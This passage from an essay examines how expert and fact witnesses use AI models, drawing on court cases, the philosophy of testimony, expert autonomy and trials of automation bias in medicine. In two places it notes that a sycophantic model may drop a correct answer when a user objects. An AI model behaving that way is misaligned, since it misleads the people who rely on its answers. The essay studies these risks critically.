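The order of events is useful evidence because an expert can hardly have copied an opinion from a text that did not yet exist. Having formed their opinions first helped the doctor in *Hoskins* and the engineer in *Ferlito*. The 3M engineer's prompt, by contrast, already contained the conclusion. The Law Gazette reported a related example, in which a solicitor had insisted on giving an expert a draft report generated by AI. Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge, called this "a gross breach of duty". That expert would have started with both the lawyer's preference and the AI's argument.

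An opinion can still be the expert's own if a model suggested it first. The respondent's expert in the oil dispute adopted the model's figure only after checking it. Scientists learn most of what they believe from other people, so a court that accepted only opinions formed before any outside suggestion would exclude most of science.

The ability to explain an opinion therefore becomes a more important test. It is also an imperfect one, because a language model supplies reasons along with its conclusion, and a clever expert can learn them overnight. A good cross-examiner will ask about something the report does not cover, such as what the price would be if renewable power spread twice as fast as the forecasts assume. An expert who has only memorised the argument will tend to repeat the report, but one who understands it can at least say which way the figure would move and roughly why.

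Mosby concludes from *Weber* that experts should not use an AI tool unless they can explain how it works and how it generated its results. Taken literally, this would rule out language models, since even the companies that build them cannot fully explain why a model wrote one sentence rather than another. It makes more sense as a rule about opinions that rest on the tool's output. The expert in *Ferlito* did not need to know how ChatGPT worked, because his reasons for the design did not depend on its output. An expert whose only support for a figure of 74 dollars is that a model produced it does need to know how the model arrived at it, but will not be able to find out.

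### Witnesses who may not be coached

The law is much stricter with witnesses of fact, who tell a court what they saw, heard or did. In England, lawyers may familiarise such a witness with how a trial works, but nobody may train them in their evidence. The leading case is *R v Momodou and Limani* (2005), which followed a disturbance at an immigration centre run by the company Group 4. The company's solicitors had arranged training for some of the officers who were going to testify. The Court of Appeal said that witnesses should give their own evidence, "so far as practicable uninfluenced by what anyone else has said". It was equally worried that training could help a liar improve a story and that an honest witness may shift the emphasis without noticing, to fit what seems to be a better memory of events. The court nevertheless upheld the trial judge's decision to continue, because the jury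 had heard about the training and the judge had criticised it severely.

Lady Justice May applied this rule to a chatbot in *R v FGD* (2026). The complainant in a rape trial was the only prosecution witness. After a day of cross-examination, the complainant searched their cloud storage and returned with screenshots showing where they had been on the night in question. The defence asked to see everything on the complainant's phone. Two documents on it contained a summary of the complainant's account and 24 likely questions from a defence lawyer, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court. The accompanying text included a promise to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is".

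The trial judge found that the complainant's use of AI was coaching and halted the case because a fair trial had become impossible. The defence had argued that no cross-examination could separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's. The Court of Appeal agreed that coaching by any means is forbidden, but reversed the decision. The complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using AI, and had sent messages to friends at the time. Only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The judges also pointed out that ordinary coaching happens in private, but here the jury could read a full record of the AI's suggestions.

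That record is of limited use because nobody in court knew what the complainant had typed, so the jury would see the suggested answers without the questions that led to them. It also couldn't show whether the complainant had remembered something because it happened or because it was in the document. The recorded interview is the stronger reason for letting the trial go ahead, because the jury can compare the later answers with it. Without such an earlier account, the defence's argument would have been much harder to answer. The court warned that judges might have to exclude evidence in an extreme case, and said that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from using AI to prepare.

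### Why opinions may change and memories may not

Suppose a witness saw a blue van leave a robbery. Before the trial, someone tells the witness that other people remember a green one, and the witness comes to think it was probably green. The court wanted to know what this person saw, but the testimony now mixes that with what the others said. The court can't separate the two, and the van is no longer there to check. The witness may be sincere and more confident than before, and the agreement between witnesses will look like corroboration even though this witness is partly repeating the others.

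Now suppose an economist estimates a price of 74 dollars, reads a better forecast and changes the estimate to 70. This helps the court, because the forecast is available to everyone, the other side's expert can check it, and the economist can explain to the court how it changed the answer. An expert's opinion depends on reasons that exist independently of the expert, so outside influence can improve it, and an expert who refused all influence would be a worse one. A memory has no such support, so a witness of fact would ideally not be influenced by anyone.

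The contrast weakens when experts cannot give their reasons. The oil trader who felt that 74 was too high but could not say why is in this respect rather like the witness to the robbery. If a chatbot had suggested 70 an hour earlier, neither the trader nor the court could tell how much of the feeling came from the market and how much from the chatbot. Many experts, including doctors and social workers, rely to some extent on practised impressions like this, and courts should probably worry more about AI suggestions to them than to an economist whose calculations are set out in a spreadsheet.

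Many experts are also witnesses of fact for part of their evidence. A social worker describes from memory what a father said on a home visit, and then gives an opinion on whether he can look after a child. Transcription therefore needs more care than the judge in *Cornwall* suggested when he treated it as a low-risk use. The Transparency Project describes research by the legal charity JUSTICE on a tool that council social workers use to record and transcribe meetings. The tool tends to fill in gaps, and the original audio does not survive. Months later, a social worker in the witness box may not recognise the meeting in the transcript. A mistaken opinion could still be challenged, but nobody could correct an invented remark by the father unless someone still remembered the conversation.

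Even lawyers who accept the strict rule for memory are unsure when it starts to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports their concern that, under proposed safeguards for English civil courts, even routine preparation and research could count as AI "influencing" a witness's evidence. There is some case for a broad reading of "influencing" when the evidence is memory, but for an expert's opinion that reading would cover almost everything the expert has ever read.

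### Mrs Justice Smith's warning

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith spoke to expert witnesses in November 2026, just after helping to lead the working group behind the proposed safeguards, which include declarations by experts who rely significantly on AI. According to So, she told them they could face searching questions in cross-examination if they failed to disclose tools that might "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. Under this approach, AI's influence on an opinion is a reason to tell the court, but does not by itself make the opinion any less the expert's own.

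She warned that two dangers, erosion of judgment and outsourcing of opinions, would end in "the loss of expert integrity". Outsourcing is the modern form of what the expert did in *Bekaert*, and professional guidance treats it just as severely. Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* describes a framework that prohibits experts from using AI in any way that effectively hands their opinion over to it. A court has a reasonable chance of detecting this from the logs, leftover comments or a few good questions.

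Erosion of an expert's skill is slower than outsourcing and harder to catch. The respondent's expert might ask a model for a first answer in every case for five years, check each one conscientiously, and defend every report well in court. Each report would contain the expert's own opinion, but the expert may have become much worse at noticing what the model leaves out. A colleague who had kept working without a model would be best placed to detect this. Smith advised experts to tell their solicitors at the start of a case how they plan to use AI, even if nobody asks. This should make outsourcing rarer, because the expert has to describe the plan before carrying it out, but the solicitor would not learn from this whether the expert could still do the work alone.

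## Why every expert depends on others

No expert works entirely alone, with or without a language model. An economist who forecasts an oil price by hand still relies on production figures that other people collected and statistical methods that others proved. This is *epistemic dependence*, which means believing something because others know it, without having the evidence oneself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it occurs throughout science and is often rational.

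### Ninety-nine authors

Hardwig, a philosopher, held many ordinary beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. He could imagine gathering it for any one belief, but life was too short to do so for all of them. To explain how such beliefs can be rational, he describes two people. A has done the research and has evidence that a claim is true. B has not done the research, but has good reasons to think that A has. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could not do the research, judge its quality or follow the argument. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

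B's reasons are unusual because they concern A, and Hardwig does not count them as evidence for the claim itself. Suppose A has good studies showing that laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy, does not work. The case against laetrile gets no stronger when B finds out about the studies. If another researcher disagrees with A, B's support for A does not help settle the dispute. One could object that B has learned something relevant, since claims that competent researchers support are more often true. Hardwig answers that B's reasons would still depend on A's, whatever we call them. This also explains Posner's objection to mouthpieces, since repeating another specialist's opinion does not strengthen the case for it.

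Scientists also depend on others, even for the evidence behind their own results. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. It reported how readily a beam of high-energy light produced short-lived "charmed" particles in a chamber of hydrogen. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig how the team had divided the work. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data.

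Many of the paper's authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in it. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory in light of the result. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Bugg expected someone to find a considerably better technique within three years, so a physicist who tried to do everything alone would have wasted the effort.

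Hardwig thinks it would be absurd to conclude that nobody knew the result. He argues that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows it. The second answer would be awkward for an expert witness, because a lawyer cannot cross-examine a community. Someone still has to tell the court who did which part of the work.

### What is left of independence

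Few projects have 99 authors, but Hardwig finds the same dependence wherever there are footnotes, since most references appeal to another researcher's authority. Scientists seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong. Independence therefore cannot mean relying on nobody, because an expert who tried that would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who trusted the right people.

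When people depend on an expert's judgment, it matters more that the expert is independent of the party paying them. Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert's view if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among specialists, who can test a biased colleague's argument for themselves. A judge often can't, so courts have good reason to worry more than physicists do about who is paying.

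No expert can verify everything behind an opinion, which limits how far they can make it their own. They can still say which parts rest on other people's work and why those people deserve trust. Hardwig writes that he can choose "where to establish my intellectual autonomy". An expert witness has less choice, because the dispute largely determines which judgments must be their own. If two companies are arguing about the future price of oil, an economist testifying may take last year's production from an official source, as Rule 703 would normally allow, but the court needs the economist's own judgment about the price.

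### Taking a colleague's word

Suppose the economist also needs to know how fast drilling costs will fall, and asks a colleague who specialises in oil fields. Philosophers call what the colleague says *testimony*, a term they use for anything one person tells another, in or out of court. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge. They disagree about how and when it entitles the hearer to believe what was said.

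*Reductionism*, which goes back at least to David Hume, requires the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Some reductionists look for reasons to trust people in general. But nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of what people say about history, medicine and physics, and people are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. Other reductionists look only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. This is manageable when a friend claims to have bought a puppy, because the hearer can go and look. It is harder to explain how a traveller can learn the way to a hotel from a stranger, or how small children learn from their parents.

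*Anti-reductionism*, which goes back to Hume's critic Thomas Reid, holds that people may believe what they are told unless there is a reason to doubt it. Some anti-reductionists add that the hearer must stay alert for such reasons. Critics object that the view would entitle a reader to believe an anonymous blogger simply because nothing seemed wrong.

A reductionist would therefore want the economist to have seen the colleague get things right, for instance by comparing old cost forecasts with what drilling later cost. This standard is nearly impossible to meet strictly, because the economist would learn the later costs from company accounts, which are also testimony. Hardwig's layperson, who checks one expert by asking others, also relies entirely on testimony. That is probably why the encyclopedia lists him among the anti-reductionists, even though he requires good reasons for trust.

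An anti-reductionist would let the economist take the colleague's word until something looked wrong. In litigation something usually does, because the colleague may belong to the same paid team, as Posner pointed out about the hydrogeologist's firm in the Indiana water case. In court, then, reductionism and anti-reductionism require nearly the same thing, a positive reason to trust this colleague on this question.

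Supporters of a third account, the *assurance view*, hold that when we tell someone something, we invite their trust and guarantee the claim, and that this guarantee is part of what justifies their belief. The standard objection is that if a friend tells you the ice cream shop is open and a stranger overhears, the friend has assured only you, but the stranger's belief seems just as well founded as yours. The objection is persuasive as far as belief goes, but a guarantee still gives the hearer someone to hold responsible if the claim turns out to be false, which matters a good deal in court.

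### Is a model's answer testimony?

Most philosophers have held that only people can testify. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) discusses a comparison from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg that supports this view. Sam takes his daughter's temperature, and the thermometer reads 38.2°C. The manufacturer has vouched for the thermometer in general, but nobody has vouched for this reading, so Sam's belief is only as good as his own grounds for relying on the instrument. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she vouches for that particular claim. By this test a language model is an instrument. Its developer may publish accuracy scores, but if the model forecasts that oil will sell for 74 dollars a barrel, nobody at the company has considered whether that is true.

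Freiman and Miller respond that people often pass on claims without vouching for them. In their example, a patrolling police officer wonders how his wife is. His question reaches her through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and the answer, that she is fine, comes back the same way. The paperboy is responsible only for carrying the message accurately, but the officer still learns from being told. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teacher teaches evolution correctly without believing it. The pupils still seem to learn about evolution, so perhaps a speaker need not believe the claim either.

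Neither example quite fits a model, because the wife knew how she was and the textbooks the teacher had read rested on biologists' evidence. Hardwig's chain of trust also has to end with someone who has the evidence. When a model gives 74 dollars, it may be repeating one forecaster's estimate, combining several, or producing a number that nobody estimated. The expert cannot tell which from the answer alone.

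Freiman and Miller settle on a middle category, *quasi-testimony*. A machine's words are quasi-testimony if its designers built it to produce something that resembles human testimony, under standards similar to those people follow when they tell each other things. An automated airport announcement is a typical case. In 2020, Freiman and Miller saw several differences between machines and people, including that machines kept to a script and could not joke. Language models now work without a script and joke on request, and Freiman and Miller had accepted that such changes would mean rethinking the category.

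Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposed "AI-testimony" as a replacement, with three conditions: the output must state something, the machine must produce and deliver it with no other person directly involved, and it must seem to the reader like something a person would say. Chatbots easily meet all three. None of the conditions concerns accuracy, though, so knowing that an answer is AI-testimony does not help an expert decide whether to believe it. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on machines as testifiers, includes a similar complaint that revising concepts to suit AI does little to answer the important questions.

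*Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) instead classifies a model by how the reader treats its answer. Someone who takes the answer at face value treats the model as a testifier, and someone who interprets it, as they would a dial, treats it as an instrument. This fits the two experts in the oil dispute rather well, since they had the same answer and only the claimant's expert took it at face value.

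Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it, because nobody can hold the machine to account. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises a related problem for research. The 99 physicists could depend on each other partly because each could answer for a share of the work, which a model cannot do. Accepting responsibility is not enough, however. The claimant's expert accepted it by signing the report, which gave the tribunal someone to blame but no better reason to believe the figure of 74 dollars.

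*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes the opposing case while discussing models' reports of their own inner states. It argues that people treat models as they treat speakers, trusting them more on some subjects than others and adjusting that trust to their record. But a careful nurse also trusts a thermometer less outside its normal range, so adjusting one's trust does not show that the source is testifying. Better evidence is that people challenge a model's claims and expect it to defend or withdraw them, which nobody expects of a thermometer. This evidence is also limited, because a sycophantic model may withdraw a correct answer as soon as the user objects.

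Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give serious weight both to the idea that chatbots make assertions and to the objections against it. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, suggests that both sides are partly right, since a model's output meets some definitions of assertion better than others. This is probably the most sensible position for expert evidence, because a court has little need to decide whether an output counts as an assertion if it knows who takes responsibility for the claim and how often the source is right.

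### Models as authorities

Other philosophers ask whether a model can be an *epistemic authority*, a source in a much better position than the user to get a subject right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems could qualify and asks how much a user should defer to them.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends *preemption* as one way to treat human authorities. Under preemption, the authority's view replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a doctor gets 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the system will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. A doctor who always defers to the system will be right 90% of the time, while one who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements will be right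 80% of the time.

The doctor does better than this if the overruling isn't random, for instance if they know something about the patient that the system does not. Lange therefore prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the system's answer counts heavily but the user's own reasons still count too. The user should defer except in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
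- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The model in the oil dispute fails the first of these, since nobody has validated it on ten-year oil prices. The last is hard to apply to a language model, because the user has little idea what it considered. The user could add the missing reason to the prompt and ask again, but a changed answer might just be sycophancy. Lange concedes that few current systems will easily meet the standard for an authority, and thinks narrow medical imaging systems with thorough clinical testing come closest.

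Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that any AI system can have genuine expertise, but argue that a person who has mastered such a system can form a hybrid with it that counts as an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, see less conflict between being a scientific instrument and being an expert, and argue that one thing might be both. The hybrid is closest to what a court would get from an economist who works with a model. The court would be poorly served if the economist had stopped contributing and left the model to settle the disputed question (cognitive outsourcing).

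### A colleague, a thermometer, a textbook and a model

An expert needs to know different things about each of these sources before relying on it.

| Source | What the expert needs to know | Who answers for the particular claim |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | That they are competent on this question, did the work, and have no motive to mislead | The colleague |
| Thermometer | That someone has calibrated it for this range, and how to use it properly | Whoever takes the reading |
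| Textbook | That specialists respect it, and that later work has not overtaken it | The author |
| Model | How often it is right on questions of this kind, and how the prompt may have affected the answer | Nobody, until a person adopts the claim |

A thermometer suits the reductionist best, because anyone can test it without asking for another opinion. Yet Freiman and Miller describe how early thermometers that used different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists had to adjust the instruments repeatedly, using theories about what might be causing the differences, before they could decide which to trust. Test questions with known answers are to an AI model what 0 and 100 degrees were to those thermometers. A high score on them is encouraging, but it does not establish how well the model forecasts the price of oil over ten years,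 which nobody can fully check until the ten years are over.

Anti-reductionism, the view that we may trust testimony by default, suits testimony from colleagues and extends fairly naturally to textbooks. A textbook's author cannot answer a reader's questions in person, but has put their name to every sentence, and thousands of readers have had the chance to find mistakes. An answer that a model writes for one expert may never have another reader who could correct it. Trusting it by default is hard to defend, since a fluent answer gives little sign that it is wrong. A columnist in Communications of the ACM suggests a more modest use for a chatbot's response, which is to learn what a lot of people say on a topic. For oil prices, that would be a summary of published opinion, which is useful if the expert presents it as one.

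A colleague is also better than a model at recognizing when to be unsure. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking, among seven ways in which a model's output differs from human judgment. A drilling specialist who has never worked in deep water will usually say so, but a model may write a confident paragraph about deep water even when it has little relevant information. Newer models may be better at admitting doubt.

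A model has some advantages over the other three. An expert can test it on hundreds of past questions in an afternoon and count the mistakes, a test no colleague would agree to. The expert has to choose questions whose answers were not in the model's training data, and has to repeat the test when the developer replaces the model. Unlike a thermometer, a model also gives reasons in words, and the expert can check these against the facts without deciding whether the model's output counts as testimony.

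The expert still has to trust that the answer left nothing out, as the respondent's expert did with the list of oil forecasts. A colleague who compiled the list could remember which forecasts they rejected and why. If a model compiled it, the expert would do better to search elsewhere for missing forecasts than to ask the model.

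## When the model does the judging

An expert who uses a model only to find oil forecasts still has most of the job to do, but one who also has the model weigh the forecasts and produce a price may have little left to judge. Most experts probably work somewhere between these extremes, so a court needs to know which parts of the job the expert gave to the model, and whether the expert would have noticed if the model had done them badly.

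### Offloading and outsourcing

In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Risko and Gilbert define offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental processing a task requires, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. According to *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, Neuroscience News' summary of the paper, people decide when to offload partly by estimating their own abilities. Those estimates can be wrong, so people may offload at the wrong times.

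A damages expert can use a spreadsheet to multiply 200 million barrels by a price, because the tribunal needed the expert to judge the price, not to do the multiplication. *Cognitive outsourcing* means letting something outside oneself settle a question that one's own judgment was meant to settle. Whether an expert is offloading or outsourcing depends on the dispute as well as the tool. If both sides agreed on the oil price but disagreed about how to discount future losses to today's money, an expert could safely take the price from a model, but not the discount rate.

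The table lists four common uses of a model, starting with the one that usually hands over the least judgment.

| Use of the model | What the expert hands over | Example from the oil dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | The search, and some of the choice of what to read | Asking for published ten-year forecasts, then reading them |
| Checking a finished view | Part of the hunt for mistakes | Settling on 70 dollars, then asking for the best objections |
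| Drafting from the expert's view | Wording, order and emphasis | Supplying a price and reasons, and asking for a chapter |
| Proposing the view | The disputed judgment itself, unless the expert works through it again | Asking for a price and adopting the answer |

The order is only rough. The respondent's expert missed the forecasts that the model left out when finding sources, a task that looks harmless. Balisagar thinks such gaps are harder to notice than they used to be. A month in a library tended to turn up books that contradicted one another or cited an unfamiliar school of thought, so a researcher could tell there was more to read. A model gives a single fluent answer, which reads the same whether it omits a little or a lot.

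### Three tests of autonomous judgment

A court can look for autonomous judgment by asking whether the expert can explain the view, would have noticed an error in it, and would revise it in response to new evidence.

The respondent's expert can explain the figure of 74 dollars, and the claimant's expert cannot.

Whether an expert would notice an error depends on the error. If the model had suggested 740 dollars, both experts would surely have noticed. If it had suggested 95, the respondent's expert would probably have seen that the published forecasts did not support it, but the claimant's expert might have copied that too. Neither would have noticed that a set of lower forecasts was missing. Experts are also bad at judging what they would have noticed, so the best way to find out is to give them answers with planted errors, as several medical experiments have done.

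Suppose a large producer announces, a month before the hearing, that it will pump far more oil than anyone expected. The respondent's expert can say that the price should fall and use the forecasts to estimate by how much. The claimant's expert can only ask the model again. Conversely, if the developer updates the model and it now gives 68 dollars, the claimant's expert has a new opinion although nothing has happened in the oil market.

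The oil trader who could not say why 74 was too high would do well at noticing errors and responding to news, but badly at explaining.

### Can a model be part of an expert's mind?

These tests assume a clear boundary between the expert and the model. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook serves as his memory. It matters to their argument that the notebook is always at hand, that Otto trusts it automatically, and that he wrote the entries after accepting them as true.

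In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this outlook to new AI tools, arguing that humans by nature build thinking systems out of both biological and non-biological parts. On this view, the economist and the model could form a single system that judged, so it may be a mistake to ask which of them did the judging. Clark does not count every source as part of the mind, however. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, he says outside information counts if it is "properly integrated" with what the brain already knows.

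Neither expert in the oil dispute fits this very well. The claimant's expert trusts the model automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook, but has not connected its answer to other knowledge. The respondent's expert has, but by checking the answer, as people do with someone else's opinion. Otto also wrote his own notebook, whereas no economist has read and accepted everything that went into a language model. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) develops a separate concept for generative AI, which can contribute to what a person intends while they are still drawing or writing. It lists creative atrophy among the risks.

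The extended mind would also be an awkward defence for opposing experts who use the same model. Otto's notebook is his alone, but if the model is part of each expert's mind, the claimant's expert and the respondent's expert share that part of their minds, including any wrong oil price in it. The defence would answer the charge that each expert outsourced their judgment, but it would undermine any claim that the two judged separately.

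People who extend their minds with a tool also come to depend on whoever controls it. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who use online AI services this way become vulnerable if the services become unavailable. A witness is usually in that position during cross-examination, without a laptop to consult.

### How a belief arrives, and whom to trust

J. Adam Carter puts more weight on how a person came to hold a belief. In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), he argues that people know something only if their belief in it is autonomous. He develops this from a thought experiment by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which a surgeon secretly implants a device in a man's head that gives him beliefs about the temperature. The beliefs are always accurate, but the man has no idea why they occur to him. Many philosophers doubt that he knows the temperature. Carter thinks part of the problem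 is that the beliefs bypassed the man's own abilities.

The claimant's expert is better off than this man, having at least chosen to consult the model. But the expert still put the 74 dollars in the report without drawing on their own knowledge of oil. Carter's approach also distinguishes between two experts who give the court identical reasons if one worked through them and the other memorised them the night before. A court would find the approach hard to apply because the difference lies in what the experts did before they testified.

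However, if bypassing one's own knowledge of a subject always ruined a belief, nobody could learn from a specialist. This problem led Hardwig to defend epistemic dependence. One answer is that choosing a good source is also an ability. Nguyen's *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* develops this idea in reply to Elijah Millgram, who argues that specialists can no longer follow one another's reasoning. Millgram says that because many practical arguments draw on several fields, nobody can check a whole argument and mistakes will accumulate.

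Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of autonomy. People exercise direct autonomy when they assess the reasons themselves, delegational autonomy when they choose whom to trust, and management autonomy when they organise several sources so that they work well together. Delegation and management require people to give up seeing all the reasons for themselves.

An economist exercises judgment by testing a model on hundreds of past questions, using it only where it did well, and having a drilling specialist review its cost figures. This is competent delegation and management, and it is probably enough for background facts, though not for the disputed price.

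Managing has also become harder. According to Balisagar, a thinly researched draft from a junior analyst used to look thin, with missing citations and unanswered questions. A model's draft looks finished even when the research was narrow. Balisagar therefore wants senior experts to review the prompts as well as the results, and to consider whether they would have asked the same questions.

### Dellsén's argument for expert autonomy

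Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020) that when an expert forms a view even though an equally good colleague already has one, the benefit goes mainly to people who rely on the experts as a group.

He calls an expert autonomous about a claim to the extent that other people's acceptance of it does not directly influence the expert's own. Direct influence means taking somebody's word for it. If a colleague shows an economist evidence for a lower price, and the economist weighs it and agrees, the influence is indirect and the economist is still autonomous.

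Linda Zagzebski, the philosopher who defends preemption, objects that people who trust their own abilities have no consistent reason to trust equally able people less. Dellsén is willing to grant this about belief, but he is interested in *expert acceptance*, his term for what people treat as given when they speak as experts. A doctor who gives a second opinion may privately suspect that the first doctor was right, but should set the first diagnosis aside because the patient wants to know what the second doctor concludes from the symptoms and test results.

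Dellsén's argument has two premises. The first is that agreement among experts is more reliable when the experts are more autonomous. The second is that more reliable agreement helps researchers in other fields build on the result and helps laypeople apply it safely. The second premise is hard to dispute. To support the first, he cites William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science who thought a theory gains special support when unrelated kinds of evidence point to it. He then offers a proof.

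The proof compares two groups of experts judging the same hypothesis, *H*. Dellsén measures the dependence in a group by taking the probability that all its members accept *H* and dividing it by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. The result is 1 if they accept independently, and higher if they tend to accept together. He assumes that each expert is as likely to accept *H* as their counterpart in the other group, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on *H* when it is true. Bayes' theorem then gives

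P(*H* | all accept) = P(*H*) × P(all accept | *H*) / P(all accept).

The numerator is the same for both groups. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so its denominator is larger and its agreement is weaker evidence for *H*.

Suppose *H* has an even chance of being true, and each of two experts accepts it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If their errors are unrelated, both accept it in 64% of true cases and 4% of false ones, so when both accept it they are right 94% of the time. Now suppose their errors are related, but only when *H* is false. They still both accept it in 64% of true cases, but if they also both accept it in 16% of false ones, they are right only 80% of the time when both accept it.

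The independent pair's advantage therefore depends mostly on the assumption that both pairs agree equally often on the truth. If the extra agreement came from true cases, raising the 64% to 76% while the 4% stayed the same, the dependent pair would be right 95% of the time, making it slightly more reliable than the independent one. This could happen when experts talk and one of them explains a flaw that the other had missed. Dellsén's definition allows for such conversations, since the influence is indirect, but his measure of dependence still counts them against the experts.

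The first premise holds up much better when one expert simply copies the other. If the second expert always repeats the first, the two agree on *H* in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones. Compared with independent experts, they agree on the truth a quarter more often and on falsehoods five times as often. When both accept *H*, they are right 80% of the time, the same as one expert alone. Dellsén also proves his result under a weaker condition, that dependence grows by a larger factor than agreement on the truth, and this case meets it.

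Dellsén writes about deference to other people, and a model may not accept anything in his sense. But the arithmetic is the same if both experts copy one model.

### When deferring would be more accurate

Dellsén concedes that autonomy does not make an individual expert more reliable. An expert who blindly trusts equally good colleagues is at least as likely to be right as one who works alone, and one who trusts a better source should do better. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, he considers and rejects two arguments that thinking for oneself benefits the thinker. *Why Think for Yourself?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, raises the difficulty that for nearly any subject, someone else is better placed to find the truth.

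In some areas of medicine, a model may now be a better judge than a doctor. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, scoring 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group, so the doctors who used it had access to better answers but mostly failed to benefit. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI.

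A system's greater accuracy can defeat the case for autonomy even for a group. In the earlier example, a doctor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a system is right on 90%. When two such doctors work independently and agree, they are right about 84% of the time. If both copy the system, they are right 90% of the time. Dellsén's proof does not rule this out, because it compares groups whose members are otherwise alike.

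Still, if copying the model were the best policy, a tribunal could ask the model directly, save two fees, and know that it had one opinion and not two. More importantly, it would need good evidence that the model is better than the experts on the question in dispute, and nobody has such evidence for ten-year oil prices. Balisagar cites a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, in which those using a model worked about 25% faster and did better work on tasks within the model's abilities. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. Models can now do many tasks they failed at in 2023, but users still need to know which tasks models can't do.

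*Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* (2025) argues that inquiring autonomously does not really conflict with deferring on matters that one cannot find out for oneself. That seems right, but an expert witness is called because they can investigate the matter themselves.

### What happens when the model is wrong

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's suggestion that one is competent enough to reject. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested for it among doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate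 errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

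The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than receiving bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another experiment that addresses this, with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI suggestions greatly improved their chance of making a correct decision, while wrong ones made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The same review notes that showing people the reasons for an AI recommendation does not consistently help and can increase their trust in a wrong one.

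Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, each experience group rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

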